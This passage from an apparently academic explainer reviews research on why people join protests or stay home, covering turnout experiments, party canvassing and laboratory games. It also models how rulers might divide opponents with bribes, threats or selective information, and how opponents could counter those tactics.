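One of the three reasons Cantoni and colleagues suggest is free riding. A march can show the government and the public that the movement is still strong, and once enough people have come to show this, one more adds little. Shadmehr's argument about easy goals is of this kind. The researchers didn't ask students whether they thought their own presence would matter, but they did find that more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views. This is weak evidence for free riding, because altruists should be more likely to march under almost any theory.

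Another reason is fear, because the students believed that a larger protest was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, as well as more likely to succeed. The higher chance of a crackdown can outweigh the safety of a larger crowd. Suppose a crackdown would injure 1,000 people regardless of crowd size, and its probability is 1% with 20,000 marchers and 10% with 100,000. The larger crowd is five times the size but ten times as likely to face a crackdown, so each marcher's risk of injury doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%.

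The third reason is reputation. Marching with 20,000 people proves commitment better than marching with half a million. Students who marched after learning that fewer others would come had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did, so they may have had more to gain by proving themselves. But there were only 18 of them. When the researchers asked 59 participants in the 2017 march why they took part, 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity, and 28 believed that the march would produce political change.

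Only the first reason is free riding. Someone who stays home because they fear a crackdown isn't leaving the work to others, and someone who wants to stand out would find a crowded march less attractive even if it needed more people. The experiment is good evidence of strategic substitutes, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from each motive.

### Climate marchers and party canvassers

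*Free-Riding for Future* repeats the design with adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. Before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, the researchers told a random two thirds of respondents what share of people in their city planned to take part or were leaning that way, which was about a third in each city. Of the 1,510 people who completed the study, about 166 marched, so the result depends less on a few people than the Hong Kong result does. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's chance of marching by an average of 0.67 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.1. The comparable estimate for the Hong Kong students is 0.55.

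In the German data, people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to march, perhaps because enthusiasm for the movement made them both optimistic and active. Without the experiment, this correlation would have suggested the opposite of what the experiment found.

An effect of this size would cancel much of an organiser's work. Suppose a speech makes everyone 10 points more likely to march at any given level of expected turnout. People then expect a bigger crowd, which puts some of them off, so turnout rises by only 6 points. If the effect were +0.67 instead of −0.67, each new marcher would attract others, and the same speech would raise turnout by about 30 points.

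This calculation extends the estimate further than the evidence supports. The information changed expected turnout by only about 4 to 6 points, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a crowd twice as large as they had expected. The estimate also assumes that the information affected people's decisions only by changing the turnout they expected. If it also changed their opinion of the movement, the estimate mixes the two effects. Because of a technical problem, the researchers didn't ask people until December whether they had marched.

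*Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) studied canvassing, or going door to door to win votes, rather than protest. Volunteers for a large party in a Western European country logged each door they knocked on in a smartphone app, so what they did could be recorded without relying on their word. Eight weeks before an election, 1,411 supporters answered what they took to be an ordinary party survey. Half of them learned from it that 37% of party members planned to canvass. This surprised most of them, since the median guess had been 10%.

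Supporters who received the figure planned to canvass for about one day less than the others, who planned about four days on average. They also knocked on 13 fewer doors, compared with an average of 35, though the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 27, so the true effect could be very small. The share of supporters who canvassed at all hardly changed, so the decline came mostly from people canvassing less rather than dropping out.

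If supporters were free riding, those who had guessed more than 37% should have done more after learning that fewer people would help than they had thought. The estimates suggest that they did less, although there were too few of them to be sure. In Hong Kong, students who had guessed too high clearly became more likely to protest, as free riding predicts, so that experiment is more convincing on this point.

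The canvassing study has better evidence about motives. In a separate survey, Hager and colleagues asked 150 activists how they would react if they learned that others were doing more than they had thought. About 35% said they would do less, 18% said they would do more, and the rest said they wouldn't change anything. Of those who would do less, 79% gave free riding as a reason in their own words. The question was hypothetical, but the answers at least show that people recognise the temptation to free ride.

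It is less clear that the temptation to stay home made sense. The party's seats depended on its share of the vote, and its volunteers reached only 1.65% of households nationally, so one volunteer's work did little to reduce the value of another's. In a strict prisoner's dilemma with payoffs like these, staying home would be just as tempting whether or not others canvassed. The volunteers may have felt that they each had a fair share to do, which was smaller when more people helped.

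The reduction came mainly from supporters with weak ties to the party, such as those who had never canvassed or had only recently joined. Supporters with strong ties showed no clear reaction, and the effect also seemed weaker where members described their local branch as close-knit. The party's organisers had assumed that enthusiasm would spread, and sent out messages such as "Everybody goes from door to door! Participate as well!" Such messages may have been wrong for many of the people the organisers most needed to persuade.

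### Two sides of the same street

If people were, as a general rule, less likely to protest when they expected more others to, opposing groups in the same city on the same day should both react that way. Hager and the same co-authors tested this at two rallies held by the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Left-wing groups organised a counter-protest at each. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters from the two sides.

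They had collected high and low turnout forecasts from experts, and each respondent saw one at random for their own side and one for the other side. For Berlin, the forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000. Respondents then rated how likely they were to attend on a four-point scale. In the table, effects on the scale are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Effect of a higher forecast | AfD supporters (567) | Counter-protesters (897) |
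|---|---|---|
| For their own side, on willingness to attend | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.03) | +0.17 (0.02 to 0.32) |
| For their own side, on the share likely to attend | −6.1 points | +5.8 points |
| For the other side, on willingness to attend | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | +0.08 (−0.08 to 0.23) |

People on the right reacted as if a larger turnout on their own side gave them less reason to join, and people on the left as if it gave them more. Neither group reacted clearly to the size of the other side.

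These results measure only whether people intended to protest. The researchers also invited people to send in a photo of themselves at the protest, but only a few did so from Berlin and nobody did from Erfurt. The effects on photos are in the same directions as the effects on intentions, but the confidence intervals for both sides include zero.

Hager's explanation is that the left had more social reasons to go. The counter-protesters knew more people who protested, and had been to an average of 6.1 protests, compared with 4.8 for the AfD supporters. Their events were also more fun, with a procession of electronic music from Berlin's nightclubs and a free concert in Erfurt, while the AfD offered speeches. They could also expect more approval. In a survey of the general population, 43% said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters and 24% said they would scorn them, compared with 20%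 and 54% for the AfD protesters.

This is plausible, but the two groups differ in many other ways, and the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. The result for the AfD supporters is surprising if people value safety in numbers. Counter-protesters outnumbered them five to one in Berlin and four to one in Erfurt, so the AfD supporters had the most to gain from a larger turnout on their own side. Hager suggests that a larger rally attracts more publicity and therefore more scorn, in which case a crowd can protect people from the police but also expose them to their neighbours' disapproval.

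### Friends and strangers

Studies of social ties seem to show that protest spreads. *Free-Riding for Future* summarises three of them. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the spread of the social network VK increased protest in Russia in 2011. Manacorda and Tesei compared mobile phone coverage with protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, and found that phones helped mobilise people during economic downturns. González used daily attendance records from Chile's 2011 school protests, and found that students were more likely to skip school on national protest days if others in their networks did.

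None of these studies isolates the effect of expected turnout. Cantoni and colleagues point out that someone who hears about a protest through a phone or a friend may simultaneously learn when and where it is, how bad the situation has become, and how many others are going. Suppose a cousin calls to say that the police have beaten a student and people are meeting in the square at six. You may go because you are angry, or because you now know where to go, even if the expected size of the crowd discourages you.

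The studies also concern neighbours, classmates and contacts, while the experiments mostly changed expectations about strangers. A follow-up in Hong Kong suggests that this difference matters. For *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered some students HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. They made a similar offer to some of the other students for estimating crowds in metro stations, to rule out effects of the money itself. The analysis covers 849 students.

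The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points. A year later, when nobody was paid, attendance was still about 5 points higher among the students who had received the offer. So nearly half of the people the offer had brought to the first march also came to the second. Their political views had hardly changed.

The researchers had also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer, from none to three quarters. The lasting effect appeared where at least half received it. In those groups, students who received the offer also reported making more new friends who were politically active. A week before the 2018 march, they were no more likely than other students to say they planned to go, but they were more likely to carry out their plans. Friends may have agreed where to meet, put pressure on one another, or made the day more enjoyable.

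This is narrower than the claim that protest spreads from friend to friend. In 2017, the offer worked about equally well regardless of how many classmates also received it. In 2018, students who had never received the offer were no more likely to march if many of their classmates had received it. People apparently stayed involved because they had marched together.

Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile their two Hong Kong experiments by distinguishing between close friends and the wider public. Strangers' participation is a substitute for yours because they can do the work for you, while your friends' participation is a complement because they keep you company. Suppose the time and risk of marching count as 4 points against going, and each friend who comes adds 1 point in favor. Feeling needed adds 3 points if you expect a small crowd and 1 if you expect a large one. You will then go to a small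 march with two friends, but to a large one only if at least four friends come.

This would also fit the canvassers, whose strong ties to the party seemed to protect them from the temptation to do less. It may fit the German rallies too, since the left-wing protesters had more connections to other protesters. But no one has yet run the most direct test, which would be to give the same people separate information about their friends and about the crowd.

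### Would people react the same way in a revolution?

Cantoni and colleagues don't think their result applies to every protest. They expect substitutes mainly in long-running movements and in protests that demand rights from partly democratic governments. In a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, they expect complements to prevail.

Each of their explanations gives a reason for this. A march that only needs to keep a movement alive can succeed without you, but an uprising may have no later march to prepare for. A government that tolerates small protests may attack large ones, so a bigger crowd can be more dangerous. Where every protest is illegal, as in North Korea, people can expect a crackdown whatever the size of the crowd, so a bigger crowd is safer. Reputation may also matter less in a one-off uprising than in a movement that has become part of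 people's identity.

These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them, and real movements don't always fit one category. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 were held regularly, and the East German government let them proceed for weeks despite the threat of a crackdown. In those respects they resembled the Hong Kong marches, yet they helped bring down the government. People who joined in September couldn't know whether they were sustaining a small movement or starting a revolution.

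Higher stakes could change the result because they change who is undecided, and information about turnout can affect only undecided people. When marching means an afternoon in the heat, these may be people who would go if they felt needed. When marchers could be killed, most of those people will stay at home whatever they hear. The undecided may then be people who would go only if a crowd protected them. Both groups could exist in the same city, and an experiment at a legal march would detect only the first.

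The experiment also tells us little about what the Hong Kong students would have done if they had expected 80% of the other respondents to march, because on average they expected about 14%. Cantoni and colleagues accept that the effect could change direction at a different level of turnout, even for the same march, as it can in Shadmehr's model.

The students also received their information privately. Someone who learned that 17% planned to march had no reason to think that everybody else had learned it too. In an assurance game, people care about what others expect as well as what others plan, so a public announcement might bring out people whom the same figure in a private survey would not. (An experiment in Kyrgyzstan on this kind of mutual knowledge belongs to the discussion of what rulers want their opponents to believe.)

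The experiments are therefore good evidence that a larger expected crowd doesn't always attract people. They also show that people free ride, or do something that looks very like it, when taking part is fairly safe and there will be other opportunities. They are much weaker evidence about attempts to overthrow a violent regime, because none of the participants faced that choice.

Running the same experiment under harsh repression would be hard to justify. Bursztyn and colleagues judged the risk to their students to be minimal because the July marches were legal and had always been peaceful. In a country where soldiers fire on crowds, information that brought even a few more people into the street could get them killed. Researchers could instead ask people there what they would do at different levels of turnout, but people can say they would protest without having to do it.

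## Whom should a ruler reward or punish in each game?

News about turnout changes only what people expect of one another. A ruler can also change people's payoffs, by paying some of them to stay at home or threatening to punish them if they don't. The game the ruler's opponents are playing determines whether this is worth doing and how many people the ruler has to pay or threaten.

### When abstention is free

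In the two-neighbour prisoner's dilemma, staying at home is better by 1 whatever the other neighbour does, so a ruler who paid people to abstain would waste money. The threat to the ruler is anyone who can reward rebels. For example, if an underground organisation gives each participant something worth 1.5, joining becomes better by 0.5. The ruler then has to stop the reward or penalise each participant by more than 0.5.

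The obvious way for a ruler to stop opponents from rewarding people who join them is to arrest the organisers and seize their funds. A ruler can also offer everyone the same benefit. The Viet Minh got rents reduced only for peasants who joined, so a government that lowered everybody's rent would have removed that reason for joining. Opponents can respond with rewards that a government can't confiscate or copy, such as the respect of friends.

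If these rewards make joining worthwhile no matter what others do, stopping one rebel does nothing to stop the next. So the ruler has to cut off the rewards at their source or deal with each recipient separately.

### Dividing two neighbours

An assurance game gives the ruler more leverage. Suppose you and your neighbour each expect the other to revolt, and the ruler publicly offers your neighbour 1.01 to stay at home. With your payoff first, the table becomes:

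| | Neighbour revolts | Neighbour abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You revolt | 3, 3 | 0, 3.01 |
| You abstain | 2, 0 | 1, 2.01 |

Whatever you do, your neighbour now does better by staying at home. You can see this, so you stay at home for a payoff of 1 rather than revolt alone for 0, even though nobody has paid you.

The bribe leaves even your neighbour worse off, with 2.01 instead of the 3 that a joint revolt would have brought. Together you lose 2.99, while the ruler pays only 1.01, so you have room to bid against the ruler. If you promise your neighbour 0.1 for revolting with you, joint revolt is worth 3.1 to them and is an equilibrium again. You could offer up to 2 before the revolt stopped being worthwhile for you, so the ruler would have to pay more than 3 to be sure of outbidding you.

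Threatening your neighbour with a penalty of 1.01 for revolting would work as well as the bribe and would be cheaper, because the ruler has to pay the bribe if your neighbour doesn't revolt, but has to carry out the threat only if they do.

A ruler who doesn't know which game people are playing might therefore choose to divide them. This wastes a little money in a prisoner's dilemma, but doing nothing in an assurance game could let a revolt succeed. Dividing people can backfire in Chicken, however, where the free rider gets 4 and a lone rebel gets 2. If your neighbour takes the money and stays at home, you will revolt because nobody else is going to, so the ruler would have to pay both of you. Hong Kong students became more likely to march when they learned that fewer others would, so buying off some marchers might have brought out others.

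### Ten people, eight of them essential

Suppose a revolt needs eight people out of ten to succeed. If it succeeds, a rebel gets 3 and an abstainer gets 2. If it fails, a rebel gets 0 and an abstainer gets 1. The ruler needs to keep only three people from joining. The other seven can't succeed without them, so they stay home even without a reward.

A bribe of 1.01 each is no longer enough. If two of the three take it, the third becomes pivotal, and would get 2.01 by taking the bribe and letting the revolt fail but 3 by joining and making it succeed. To be sure of all three, the ruler has to offer each just over 2, or just over 6 in total. Paying all ten at this rate would cost more than 20.

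The price of stopping a revolt depends on how many people it can spare. If it needs all ten, the ruler has to detach only one, for just over 2, but if it needs four, the ruler has to detach seven, for just over 14. Opponents can protect themselves by choosing tactics that need fewer people or by recruiting more people than they need. For example, if a revolt needs eight people, expanding the group from ten to twelve would raise the price of stopping it from about 6 to about 10.

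(With so few people, a prisoner's dilemma isn't quite free for the ruler either, because eight people who each knew that they were essential would have reason to go through with the revolt.)

### Why unequal offers are cheaper

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analysed the same problem in business, where one party makes deals with many others whose choices affect one another. He found that when the offers are public, the inefficiency comes from the deals' effect on anyone who refuses. In a revolt, each person who accepts the ruler's offer makes holding out less attractive for the rest.

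Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, describes the standard "divide and conquer" scheme. The ruler ranks people and offers each one enough to make abstaining worthwhile if everyone higher on the list abstains and everyone lower revolts. Suppose there are eleven people with the straight-line payoffs used earlier, so that a rebel gets 3x and an abstainer gets 1 + x when a share x of the others revolt. Joining is then better by 2x − 1, and the ruler has to pay slightly more than that:

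| Place on the list | Share of the others who might still revolt | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 50% | 0 |
| 7 to 11 | 40% or less | no payment needed |

The total is just over 3, although all eleven people are alike. If the ruler had to offer everyone the same amount, each offer would have to be more than 1, for a total of more than 11, because otherwise a revolt by all eleven would still be an equilibrium.

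Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asks what changes if the party making the offers is barred from treating people differently or from steering them towards its preferred equilibrium. In this example, a ban on unequal offers more than triples what the ruler has to pay. Opponents could try to impose such a ban themselves by agreeing to accept only deals that are open to everyone, as a trade union does when it bargains for all its members. A ruler who can already get people to expect no revolt doesn't need to pay anyone.

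Bribes also work better in public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can sometimes succeed if everyone can see them, but not if they are secret and people who receive a surprising offer don't revise their beliefs about what others were offered. You stayed at home unpaid because you knew about your neighbour's bribe. If the ruler had paid in secret, you might have revolted.

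*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) adds penalties and sabotaged communication to the list of tactics, and considers both the stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of another round, two neighbours who reciprocated each got 1 more than they would have by exploiting the other.

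A ruler could break up this cooperation by paying one of them a little over 1 to stay out permanently. It might be cheaper to make them less likely to meet again, for example by transferring one of them to another town. If the chance of another round falls to 30%, exploiting a reciprocator yields 4.43, compared with 4.29 for reciprocating, so neither needs a bribe. Opponents who belong to a national organisation are harder to separate because they can expect to work together again after a move.

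### The influential and the lukewarm

These schemes guarantee that no revolt occurs, but a ruler who only wants to make one less likely can spend much less. In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) studied a planner who wants a joint project to succeed and must decide which participants to subsidise. Their reasoning also applies in reverse to a ruler who wants a revolt to fail.

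Suppose a revolt needs both you and your neighbour. Taking part in a successful revolt adds 10 to your payoff and 4 to your neighbour's. Joining subtracts 4 from yours and 2 from theirs, whether or not the revolt succeeds. You should join if you think your neighbour's chance of joining is at least 40%, and your neighbour should join if they think yours is at least 50%. In a global game with precise private information, people revolt if these two thresholds add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 90%.

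The ruler needs to push the sum above 100%. That takes a payment of just over 1 to you, or just over 0.4 to your neighbour, who cares less about winning. Making sure your neighbour abstains whatever you do would cost more than 2.

In a large crowd, people also differ in how much their participation contributes. The ruler gets the most for each dollar from people with the highest ratio of influence to the benefit they get from taking part in a victory. For example:

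| Group | Influence of each person | Benefit from taking part in a victory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockers | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Students | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Committed organisers | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |

The ruler should pay the dockers, although the organisers may seem more dangerous. Organisers care so much about winning that their decisions depend heavily on whether they expect to win, so they will be discouraged anyway if the dockers drop out. Caring about winning here means gaining more from taking part in a victory than from watching it, so someone can hate the government and still care little about winning. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* gives a related rule for schemes that guarantee the result. The rule starts with the people who have the lowest "weights", which measure how strongly their payoffs respond to a change in what they do.

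The best target doesn't depend on the cost of joining, the size of a group, or the quality of its information. People who are close to changing their minds are therefore not necessarily the best ones to bribe.

Sákovics and Steiner wrote for someone who wants people to join, so their advice also applies to a movement deciding where to spend its own money. The movement should support the dockers too, perhaps with a strike fund, so it and the ruler will be bidding for the same people. Shopping-mall owners similarly give large rent discounts to well-known department stores, which attract customers for the other shops but depend little on them.

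Heijmans, however, finds that a planner who has to make offers before knowing which outcome will be best should give identical people equal, partial payments. But a ruler facing overthrow seldom doubts which outcome is best for them, so unequal offers seem more relevant here.

Small payments may also do nothing. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) assumes that people stay in an existing equilibrium for as long as it remains one. If you and your neighbour are already revolting together, a bribe of 0.9 won't stop either of you, because 3 is still better than 2.9. On this assumption, the ruler has to pay enough to destroy the equilibrium or take away the option of revolting, perhaps with a curfew. This assumption seems more realistic for a crowd already in the street, and the global game seems more realistic for people still deciding whether to go.

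### Making the victim pay for the bribe

So far the ruler has paid for the bribes, but in the model from *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), a ruler can abuse one group of citizens and share the proceeds with another. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) uses a version with one leader and two citizens. When the leader robs a citizen, the citizen loses 6 and the leader gains 3, because half of what the leader takes is destroyed. Resistance always costs something, and it succeeds only if both citizens resist.

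If the leader robs both citizens, they are in an assurance game and can stop the robbery by resisting together. If the leader robs only one and gives 1 of the 3 taken to the other, a selfish beneficiary has no reason to resist. The victim can't win alone, so neither resists. The leader keeps 2, less than the 6 from robbing both, but doesn't risk their joint resistance.

Weingast argued that limits on rulers last only if rulers benefit from respecting them. Citizens can create that incentive if they expect to face the ruler repeatedly. Suppose everyone understands that if one citizen fails to defend the other, cooperation between them will end and the ruler will rob both from then on. The beneficiary then has a selfish reason to defend the victim. With the payoffs in this example, the threat is strong enough if people value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

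But repetition also helps the leader, who can remember which beneficiary resisted and rob that person next. Cason and Mui point out that this threat can discourage even a beneficiary who wants to help. If the victim turns out to be selfish, the beneficiary will have taken a risk for someone who won't do the same for them.

### Testing it in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had students play this game for money, in groups of one leader and two citizens. The instructions used neutral words that didn't reveal the game was about oppression. When leaders robbed both citizens in the first ten rounds, the citizens successfully resisted together 69% of the time. Leaders soon learned to divide the citizens instead, and after round ten, 95.5% of robberies had only one victim.

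In some sessions, the two citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The leader knew about these messages but couldn't read them. In the later rounds, leaders robbed at least one citizen this often:

| | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | below 45% |

Repetition alone helped somewhat, but less reliably than it appears from this table. Without messages, leaders in groups that lasted a random number of rounds, eight on average, still robbed someone 87.9% of the time. This was not significantly different from the rate with a new group every round.

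In single encounters, when both citizens said they would resist, they did so together between 48% and 70% of the time, depending on the type of session. When the beneficiary didn't promise to resist, they resisted together at most 4% of the time. The messages shouldn't have helped if everyone had been selfish, because a beneficiary's promise to resist would have been worthless. The victim's message mattered less than the beneficiary's, presumably because nobody doubted that the victim wanted help.

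Some beneficiaries were evidently willing to give up money to stop the leader. They wanted to resist if the victim would too, so for them the situation was still an assurance game after the bribe. A ruler who tries to bribe such people has to overcome both their concern for the victim and their selfish interest in resisting. However, the amounts at stake were small, and people willing to lose a few dollars to help a stranger may not be willing to risk prison.

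### Does punishing a few people deter the rest?

Leaders in the experiment did punish beneficiaries who resisted. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader robbed someone in at least six rounds, only the beneficiary had resisted at the start. The leader made that beneficiary the next victim in eight of those nine games.

Cason and Mui then changed the citizens' labels at random every round, so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted before. Without messages, the share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%. This is good evidence that the fear of being singled out had deterred people. It also supports using anonymity as a counter-measure, as sailors did when they signed in a circle to hide their ringleaders.

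But punishment can also anger other people. In the two-neighbour assurance game, cutting a lone rebel's payoff to −3 raised the break-even belief from 50% to 80%. If anger at the punishment also raises the joint-revolt payoff from 3 to 4, the break-even belief is 67%, so the punishment still deters revolt. The joint-revolt payoff would have to double to 6 to bring the break-even belief back to 50%.

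The experiment doesn't show whether anger is ever that strong. Citizens often resisted when leaders robbed both of them, which suggests that harming everyone unites people more than harming a few. But those citizens were defending their own money, so we can't tell whether harm to somebody else would have angered them.

Indiscriminate punishment has a clearer drawback for the ruler, because it makes staying at home dangerous too, as it did for some Salvadoran villagers.

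Opponents can also share the losses from punishment. Suppose the ruler in the ten-person example has three people beaten on their way to the revolt, and a beating is as bad as losing 3. If those three expect this, they do better by staying at home, and the revolt fails. But if all ten rebels share the losses through a fund, each loses 0.9. Taking part in a victory is worth 1 more than watching it, so all ten can still gain by going. The fund would have to compensate people fully, which may be possible for fines and lost wages but not for deaths.

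### Will the ruler keep the promise?

A promised bribe is much weaker than one that is certain to arrive. Suppose all ten people expect one another to revolt, and the ruler promises three of them 100 each, to be paid next month. If one of the three stays at home, the other nine will still win, and the ruler won't be there to pay. That person would get 2 by staying at home and 3 by joining, so they should join the revolt, and a larger promise wouldn't change this. The threat of prison after the revolt has the same weakness.

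If the ruler pays in advance, people can take the money and revolt anyway. In return, the ruler could require something they can't undo, such as leaving the country or publicly denouncing the movement. The ruler's opponents can make this less effective by promising to forgive people who come back.

If the revolt collapses, the ruler may no longer see a reason to pay the promised rewards. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, analyses this temptation for a leader who needs supporters, called captains, to defeat rivals. Once the rivals are gone, the leader would rather keep the money, so captains who foresee this won't fight.

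Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet and talk. If the leader cheats one of them, the others find out and stop trusting the leader too. The leader can then keep all the revenue, but will face the next challenger without support and lose. Rearranging Myerson's condition gives the largest share of revenue that the leader can credibly promise to the captains:

p × λ / (λ + δ).

Here p is the chance of defeating a challenger with the captains' help, λ is the expected number of challengers per year, and δ is the leader's annual discount rate. If p is 50% and δ is 5%, a leader who expects a challenger every five years can credibly promise 40% of revenue. One who expects a challenger every fifty years can credibly promise only 14%, and one who expects no more challengers can't credibly promise anything.

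The same problem applies to people whom a ruler has paid to abandon a revolt. They can expect the payments to continue only while the ruler still fears them. They would therefore be wise to stay organised, so that they could threaten to revolt again if the payments stopped.

A ruler who divides supporters by dealing with each one separately can credibly promise rewards to fewer of them, and Myerson proved that such a ruler would always gain by being able to commit to rewarding more. But supporters who can tell each other about broken promises can also plan to overthrow the ruler.

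## What should a ruler want opponents to believe about one another?

Bribes and threats cost a ruler money, and it may be cheaper to change what opponents expect of one another. The expectations a ruler should encourage depend on the game:

| | People expect few others to join | People expect many others to join |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | They stay at home | They join |
| Chicken | They join | They stay at home |
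| Prisoner's dilemma | They stay at home | They stay at home |

In an assurance game, the ruler should make the opposition look small. In the two-neighbour version, you revolt if you think your neighbour's chance of joining is above 50%, so lowering your estimate from 60% to 40% keeps you at home. If people's choices are strategic substitutes, as in Chicken, the ruler should instead spread reports of a huge turnout, so that people think the protest can succeed without them. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither message makes a difference.

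The advice about substitutes is an inference from turnout experiments, such as the one in which Hong Kong students became less likely to march after learning that more people planned to march than they had expected. Researchers supplied the figures in those experiments, so the results don't show that any government has kept people at home by exaggerating the size of a crowd. A televised announcement could also have a different effect from the private figures the students received.

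If friends attract people to a march and strangers put them off, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, a ruler who wants to keep people at home would do best to have each of them believe that the march will be huge but that none of their friends are going.

### Knowing that others know

A ruler will struggle to make opposition look small when nearly everyone is discontented and people talk. But in an assurance game, people may still not act after learning that others share their views. Suppose you see the result of a secret ballot in which 90% of your town opposed the government. If you think nobody else has seen it, you have little reason to expect a crowd to protest tomorrow. To expect one, you also need to believe that others have seen the result and that they think you have too.

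A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies help people coordinate because those present can see that everyone else is watching the same thing.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 how badly coordination can fail without common knowledge. In a version of his argument, you and your neighbour are in the assurance game if the soldiers have left town, but revolt is hopeless if they haven't. They rarely leave, and only you can see the barracks. One night you see them go, and you text your neighbour. Your phones automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, but each message has a 10% chance of getting lost.

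If you receive no confirmation, either your text got lost (a 10% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (90% × 10%, or 9%). So there is a 53% chance that your neighbour has heard nothing and will stay at home, and you are better off staying at home too. If your neighbour gets your text but receives no reply to the confirmation, there is again a 53% chance that the confirmation got lost and you are staying at home, so your neighbour also stays at home. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. You can therefore both stay at home even when each of you knows that the soldiers have gone and that the other knows it too.

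The result depends on how confident people need to be that others will join them. If you needed only a 40% chance of company, the 47% chance that your text had arrived would be enough for you to come out. Talking in the street would also solve the problem, because each of you would see the other hear the news.

### Telling people different things

A ruler can create this kind of doubt deliberately. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Li, Song and Zhao (2021) worked out that a ruler trying to prevent a coordinated attack should tell some people the truth about the regime's strength and tell others that the regime is slightly stronger than it is.

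For example, suppose citizens revolt if they think a revolt has more than a 50% chance of success. The ruler always follows the rule in this table, and everybody knows the rule:

| Regime's true strength | How likely this is | Share of citizens a revolt needs | What citizens hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | It can't succeed | All hear "strong" |
| Middling | 45% | More than 60% | 40% hear "strong", 60% hear "middling" |
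| Weak | 35% | More than 30% | 70% hear "middling", 30% hear "weak" |

Someone who hears "strong" calculates a 53% chance that it is true and stays at home. If the regime is middling, the other 60% of citizens know the truth, but they also know that they are too few to win. They stay at home as well, so the regime survives.

This protects a weak regime. Someone who hears "middling" thinks there is a 52% chance that the regime is middling, in which case a revolt would fail. So these people stay at home, and the 30% who hear "weak" can't win without them. No regime ever falls, although a united population could overthrow four out of five.

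If the ruler had to tell everyone the same thing, reassuring news could prevent a revolt only if, whenever people heard it, a strong regime was at least as likely as a vulnerable one. If citizens revolted whenever the odds allowed it, even the best public message would save the regime at most 40% of the time.

The scheme works only if the ruler commits to the rule in advance and is people's only source of information. It also fails if people tell one another what they heard. Two neighbours who had heard "strong" and "middling" would realise that the regime was middling. A ruler who relies on the scheme therefore has a reason to stop people from talking to one another, even if none of them says anything critical.

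### An experiment in Kyrgyzstan

Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, tested whether it matters that others know, for an activity much safer than revolt. They surveyed 5,201 women in 150 villages in rural Kyrgyzstan. In a representative sample, 92% wanted women to be more active in politics. But on average, women guessed that only 69% of Kyrgyz women wanted this, and that their neighbours would guess 61%.

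The researchers told some women that, according to an expert, one in ten people wanted women to be more active. They told the others that an expert had put the figure at seven in ten. (Both were real estimates, the lowest and highest from 13 social scientists.) They also told about half of each group that many of their neighbours had heard the same thing. A few days later, a local organisation held a meeting about community grants and recorded who came. The estimates imply roughly these attendance rates:

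| Expert's estimate of support | Heard only the estimate | Also heard that neighbours knew it |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Seven in ten | 17.6% | 16.2% |

The estimate of support alone made no clear difference to attendance. Adding that neighbours knew it too shifted the comparison by 3 points in favour of the optimistic estimate. This is weak evidence, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The fall of 3.6 points in the first row is much less likely to be chance. The change in the second row is small and could easily be chance, but it isn't a rise.

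Publicizing that support was low kept some women away, but publicizing that it was high did not bring more of them out. A ruler would find this more encouraging than an opposition movement would.

Esenaliev and colleagues think women feared disapproval. In a later survey, they asked women to imagine opposing women's activism in a village that also opposed it. When the scenario said that everyone in the village knew about this shared opposition, the share who would punish a woman for attending a meeting rose from 0.3% to about 1.4%, a large relative increase but still very few women. The share who would praise her fell by about 4 percentage points, so losing approval may have mattered at least as much as fearing punishment.

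Esenaliev and colleagues mention strategic substitutes as another possible reason why the optimistic estimate alone didn't increase attendance. Some women may have stayed home because they expected others to go in their place. The women also learned only that many neighbours had heard the estimate, which is well short of common knowledge. A meeting about grants is safe however few people attend, so the experiment can't show how much common knowledge would matter in a revolt.

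### What Chinese censors delete

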